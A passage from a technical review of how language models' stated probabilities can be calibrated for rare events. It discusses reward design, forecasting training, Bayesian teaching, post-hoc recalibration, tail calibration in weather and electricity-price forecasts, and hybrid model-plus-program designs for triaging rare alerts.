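The model trained only for correct answers was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37%, so it must have claimed near-certainty on almost every answer. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated that error while barely reducing accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 without it. But on unfamiliar tests, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, which matters for triage because a new kind of attack would also be unfamiliar to the model.

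These probabilities describe how likely the model's own answer is to be right, and accuracy in most of the tests was far from 0 or 100%. Nearer those extremes, the scale on which a model answers becomes important. Tan and colleagues prove that a sound reward leads a model restricted to whole percentages to pick the one just above or just below its real estimate. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the choices are 0 and 1%. Zero gets a smaller expected penalty under the Brier score, so this training would teach a model to call any risk below 0.5% impossible. A logarithmic penalty would rule out zero and push the model to 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Letting the model answer in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, avoids the problem.

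### Learning from resolved forecasts

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast real events. The model received a Polymarket question with earlier news headlines and output a probability, and its reward was a Brier penalty based on the actual outcome. Training used 10,000 market questions, and a larger run added 100,000 generated by software. The questions appeared in date order, and none was repeated, because a model can memorize the outcome of a question it has already been trained on.

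The test used 1,265 later questions. Averaged over seven runs, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062 and improved its Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190. The trained model's Brier score was better than that of OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but much worse than that of the market prices (0.151). Turtel and colleagues measured calibration in ten groups of equal size, so the group with the lowest forecasts held only about 126. Even if none of the events in that group had happened, their true rate could have been above 2%.

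One version of the training pushed the model's forecasts toward 0% and 100%. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered exactly 0. Overall, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. The cause was the rescaling step in GRPO, which also kept Canale's larger penalty for closing real attacks from working. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on outcomes at several dates before each event resolves, also explains how this step can distort stated probabilities.

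Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model answers 0 in half of its attempts and 10% in the other half. If the event does not happen, 0 scores better by 0.01. If it does, 10% scores better by 0.19. On average the honest answer wins, because

$$0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.01.$$

Rescaling makes the gap between the better and worse scores the same size every time. A forecast of zero that scores better nine times out of ten then scores worse by the same margin the tenth time, so training pushes the model towards forecasting zero. Without the rescaling, only 8% of the forecasts were in the extreme ranges, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese. With extra safeguards and the larger training set, 13% of the forecasts were in those ranges.

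Training on more questions may help with ordinary forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a model that was trained on tens of thousands of questions written from the news but has not yet been tested in a tournament against human experts. More questions help much less with catastrophes. If all 110,000 of Turtel and colleagues' training questions had concerned events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, about 11 of those events would have happened.

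### Imitating an ideal reasoner

A model can also learn from a teacher that calculates how uncertain it should be. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Communications*), models acted as a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. There were 624 possible types of customer, with different preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time. The teacher, a conventional program, used Bayes' rule to track the probability of each type.

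Qiu and colleagues then trained three small open-weight models to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. They trained other versions of the models on the customer's true choices. Without this training, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 37% of the time after five rounds, barely better than chance. Training on the true choices raised this to 61%, and training on the program's recommendations raised it to 76%, close to the program's 81%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the program's educated guesses to stay uncertain when it had little evidence. The skill also transferred to booking hotels and shopping online.

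*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined the internal activity of the trained models. The model taught by the Bayesian program agreed with the program's choices 84% of the time, against 69% for the model taught with true answers. Its beliefs about the customer were also easier to read from its internal activity, and it made better use of them. When it erred, it tended to favour the program's second choice. It was still too decisive, putting more probability on its chosen flight than the program did, so anyone comparing that probability with an action threshold would have to correct it first.

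The task is also a weak test of base-rate neglect, because the program initially treated all 624 types as equally likely. With equal priors, a reasoner who ignores the initial base rates gets the same answer as one who uses them. The same method could train models on rare events, since a program can generate cases with any prior. A model trained on problems like the cab problem, with base rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, would at least have practised the arithmetic, but it would still need a source for the base rates.

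### Correcting answers afterwards

An organisation that cannot retrain a model can use a record of the model's past answers to adjust new ones. If 20 of 10,000 alerts that a model rated at 5% turned out to be real, 0.2% is a better estimate for the next alert with that rating. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a more flexible version, in which a small language model reads the question and a larger model's forecast, then produces a corrected forecast. A small model with one billion parameters was enough, and the larger model can be a commercial model whose workings are secret. The second model in the HotpotQA experiment did a similar job, reducing the error from 0.37 to 0.07 on familiar questions but only from 0.46 to 0.24 on unfamiliar ones.

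Adjusting confidence in a whole answer is crude if the answer mixes true and false statements. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) breaks each answer into single claims and adjusts the confidence in each. This reduced calibration error on factual questions but failed on questions with a false premise. GPT-4 made its worst medical estimate on such a question, which wrongly called the patient's condition a urinary infection.

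A correction fitted to past alerts can account for their base rate even if no one states it. The correction becomes wrong when the base rate changes. It also can't distinguish a serious alert from a trivial one if the model rated both at 5%.

### Why the extremes can stay wrong

Mistakes about very rare events barely affect average calibration error or the Brier score. If a model estimates a 1-in-10,000 risk as 1% in one of every hundred answers, this adds only about 0.0001 to its average calibration error. The lowest error in the HotpotQA experiment was 300 times larger. Training that minimises an average will therefore mostly reduce other errors.

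Tan and colleagues show that another reward can help with this. One of their schemes combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores, and honest answers still score best on average. Suppose a model calls an alert harmless and puts the risk of being wrong at 1 in a million when the true risk is 1 in 10,000. It loses tens of thousands of times as many points under this scheme as under the Brier score. They tested the scheme on mathematics and HotpotQA, not on rare events, and no reward can make up for outcomes missing from the model's training. In such situations, the model's probability depends on how it happens to generalise.

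### Wind, record heat and electricity prices

Weather forecasting offers the best-measured test of calibration at the extremes, because forecasters learn the outcome every few hours at thousands of places. Their forecasts are whole distributions, so they can be wrong both about whether an extreme will happen and about how bad it will be. Let *F*(*x*) be the forecast probability that the outcome *Y*, such as wind speed, will be at most *x*. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call forecasts tail calibrated at a threshold *t* if

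$$P(Y>t) = \mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]$$

and

$$P\big(F_t(Y) \le u \mid Y>t\big) = u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

$$\text{where} \quad F_t(x) = \frac{F(x)-F(t)}{1-F(t)} \quad \text{for } x \ge t.$$

The first condition, occurrence, requires the outcome to exceed *t* as often as the forecasts predict on average. The second, severity, requires outcomes above *t* to fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution above *t* a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other share. An alarm that is simply real or false has no severity, so only the occurrence condition applies. A forecaster could meet that condition by giving the base rate every day, so tail calibration is not enough without some ability to distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

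The study used three-day forecasts from the UK Met Office for 124 weather stations, and defined extreme wind as anything above 12.5 metres per second, roughly one reading in 40. A standard statistical model, trained on the average score, was well calibrated overall but underestimated extreme winds. Adding a penalty for errors in the tail reduced the tail calibration error by 65% but increased the overall calibration error by 187%. The gain in the tail was still larger in absolute terms, because the overall error had been so small.

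The trade-off arose because the statistical model was too simple to fit both ordinary and extreme winds. It was smaller for a neural network. When the network's training score gave extra weight to errors above the threshold, calibration improved by 49% in the tail and by 10% overall. However, 100 networks that differed only in the randomness of their training had almost the same average score but very different calibration in the tail, which is a problem for anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard. There was not enough data to study stronger winds.

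*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) examined forecasts of much rarer events, record temperatures over the world's land areas in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every reading from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour of day. The highest of those roughly 1,200 readings would be exceeded by a new reading less than once in 1,000 times in a stable climate. The study compared two AI systems with the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, which runs many simulations from slightly different starting points. It also included a version of that forecast with a standard statistical correction.

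| Forecast | Records observed ÷ records forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | about 0.95 | 11–21% |

The correction improved the physics-based forecasts on average, but they went from predicting too few records to predicting about 40% more than occurred. A hospital that judged the corrected forecasts only by the records they missed would have thought them as good as the AI forecasts.

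The result for WeatherNext 2 is the strongest evidence against pessimism about the extremes, because its developers trained it on an ordinary average score. Its training data probably included many examples of similar weather, though, because weather that is rare in one place is often common elsewhere. For example, a record July temperature in London is normal in Madrid.

In *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, Wessel and Allen (2026) correct forecasts of extreme outcomes after training. Their method divides the possible outcomes into ranges, adjusts the shape of the forecast within each range to match past outcomes, and rescales the probabilities so that each range gets the right total. They applied it to German electricity prices, which were negative in 1.9% of hours. The calibration error for the size of negative prices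 fell from 0.061 to 0.005; with a standard correction, it was 0.064. Overall calibration also improved, but the average score became about 2% worse.

The correction improved the forecasts of how far prices fell, but it would add little to a yes-or-no alarm. The forecasts already had the frequency of negative prices nearly right, and the correction moved it from 6% off in one direction to 5% off in the other. The method also relearned its adjustments every week from the previous 182 days, which would contain about 80 negative hours at the average rate. If prices were negative in one hour in 10,000, most 182-day periods would contain none.

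General-purpose forecasting models are closer to language models, because they train on many kinds of data and then predict a series they have never seen. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang et al., 2025) tested five of them on data ranging from blood glucose to crime and found most calibration errors near or below 5%. But its main measure covered only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so it could not detect the errors that the wind study found.

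Checking the tail separately also makes sense for language models, because models with the same average score can perform differently there. The success in predicting record heat may not carry over, however. Weather follows the same physics everywhere, and data from a missed heatwave in one country helps train a model for another. There is no comparable record of nuclear attacks, and people planning an attack on a network may change their methods once they learn how the detector works.

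### Letting the model read and a program calculate

If training cannot make a model's very small probabilities reliable, an organisation can avoid asking for them. A person chooses the base rate, the model judges only the evidence, and a program combines the two. Parts of this approach have been tested. The models Li and Rui tested often gave a stated base rate too little weight when it appeared beside a vivid description, so putting the base rate in the prompt is not enough. Filbry and colleagues found that using code made the calculation reliable, but their problems stated every rule.

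*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan et al., 2026) tested the fullest separation of the language model from the probability calculation, in a system that interviews patients. The language model turns each reply into a finding, such as a fever, with one of five labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely". It never receives the disease probabilities. A separate program looks up how common each finding is in each disease, updates the probabilities, and chooses the next question. The program makes a diagnosis when one disease passes a set probability, and otherwise defers to a doctor. To use the system in another population, a hospital can replace the base rates without retraining the language model.

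In one test, the tables came from about a million artificial patient records covering 49 diseases. Small language models using this program diagnosed simulated patients better than larger models from the same families working alone. To check whether good tables alone explained the result, Kesmen and colleagues also had a leading language model fill in the tables. The system still did better than that model did when acting as the doctor. The model's estimates of the strength of the evidence were evidently good enough, but it used them less well in conversation than the program did.

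This design would need two changes before it could be applied to rare catastrophes. The program treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it counts three symptoms with one cause as three pieces of evidence. It also waits for a disease to become probable, but a patient with a 90% chance of influenza and a 5% chance of meningitis needs someone to act on the possible meningitis. The stopping rule would need a separate action threshold for each danger. Even with these changes, the language model's errors would limit the program's accuracy, because the program would calculate correctly from a finding the model had invented.

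The tests used simulated patients and measured whether the system named the right disease, not whether it gave accurate probabilities to very rare ones. Planting rare cases among ordinary ones would test part of what was missed. Canale did something similar with simulated attacks, but the attacks weren't rare, making up more than half of the alerts. No published trial appears to have had a language-model analyst work through a realistic queue containing a few planted signals of catastrophe.

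Planted cases can be used to measure the likelihood ratio, which is all the program needs from the model, but not the base rate, because the tester decides how many to plant. Suppose one case in ten in a test is an attack, and the model is well calibrated on that test. If it rates an alert at 90%, the odds of an attack have risen from 1:9 to 9:1, which is a likelihood ratio of 81. In a real queue with one attack in 10,000 alerts, the program would combine that ratio with the lower base rate and get a probability of 0.8%.

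Testing the model on a set where half the cases are attacks makes the measurement far easier. For an event with a base rate of one in a million and an action threshold of 1 in 10,001, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 100, which corresponds to a rating of 99% in such a test. If the model flags 90% of the planted attacks and none of about 330 varied harmless cases, that is enough to show that its flags have this likelihood ratio. Checking directly that a stated risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases.

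The test would have to be repeated for each version of the model, since training runs with the same average score can differ in the tail. Its results also might not hold for attacks unlike the planted ones. The small models that Canale trained did worst on attack types they had not seen in training, and a tester can plant only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of.
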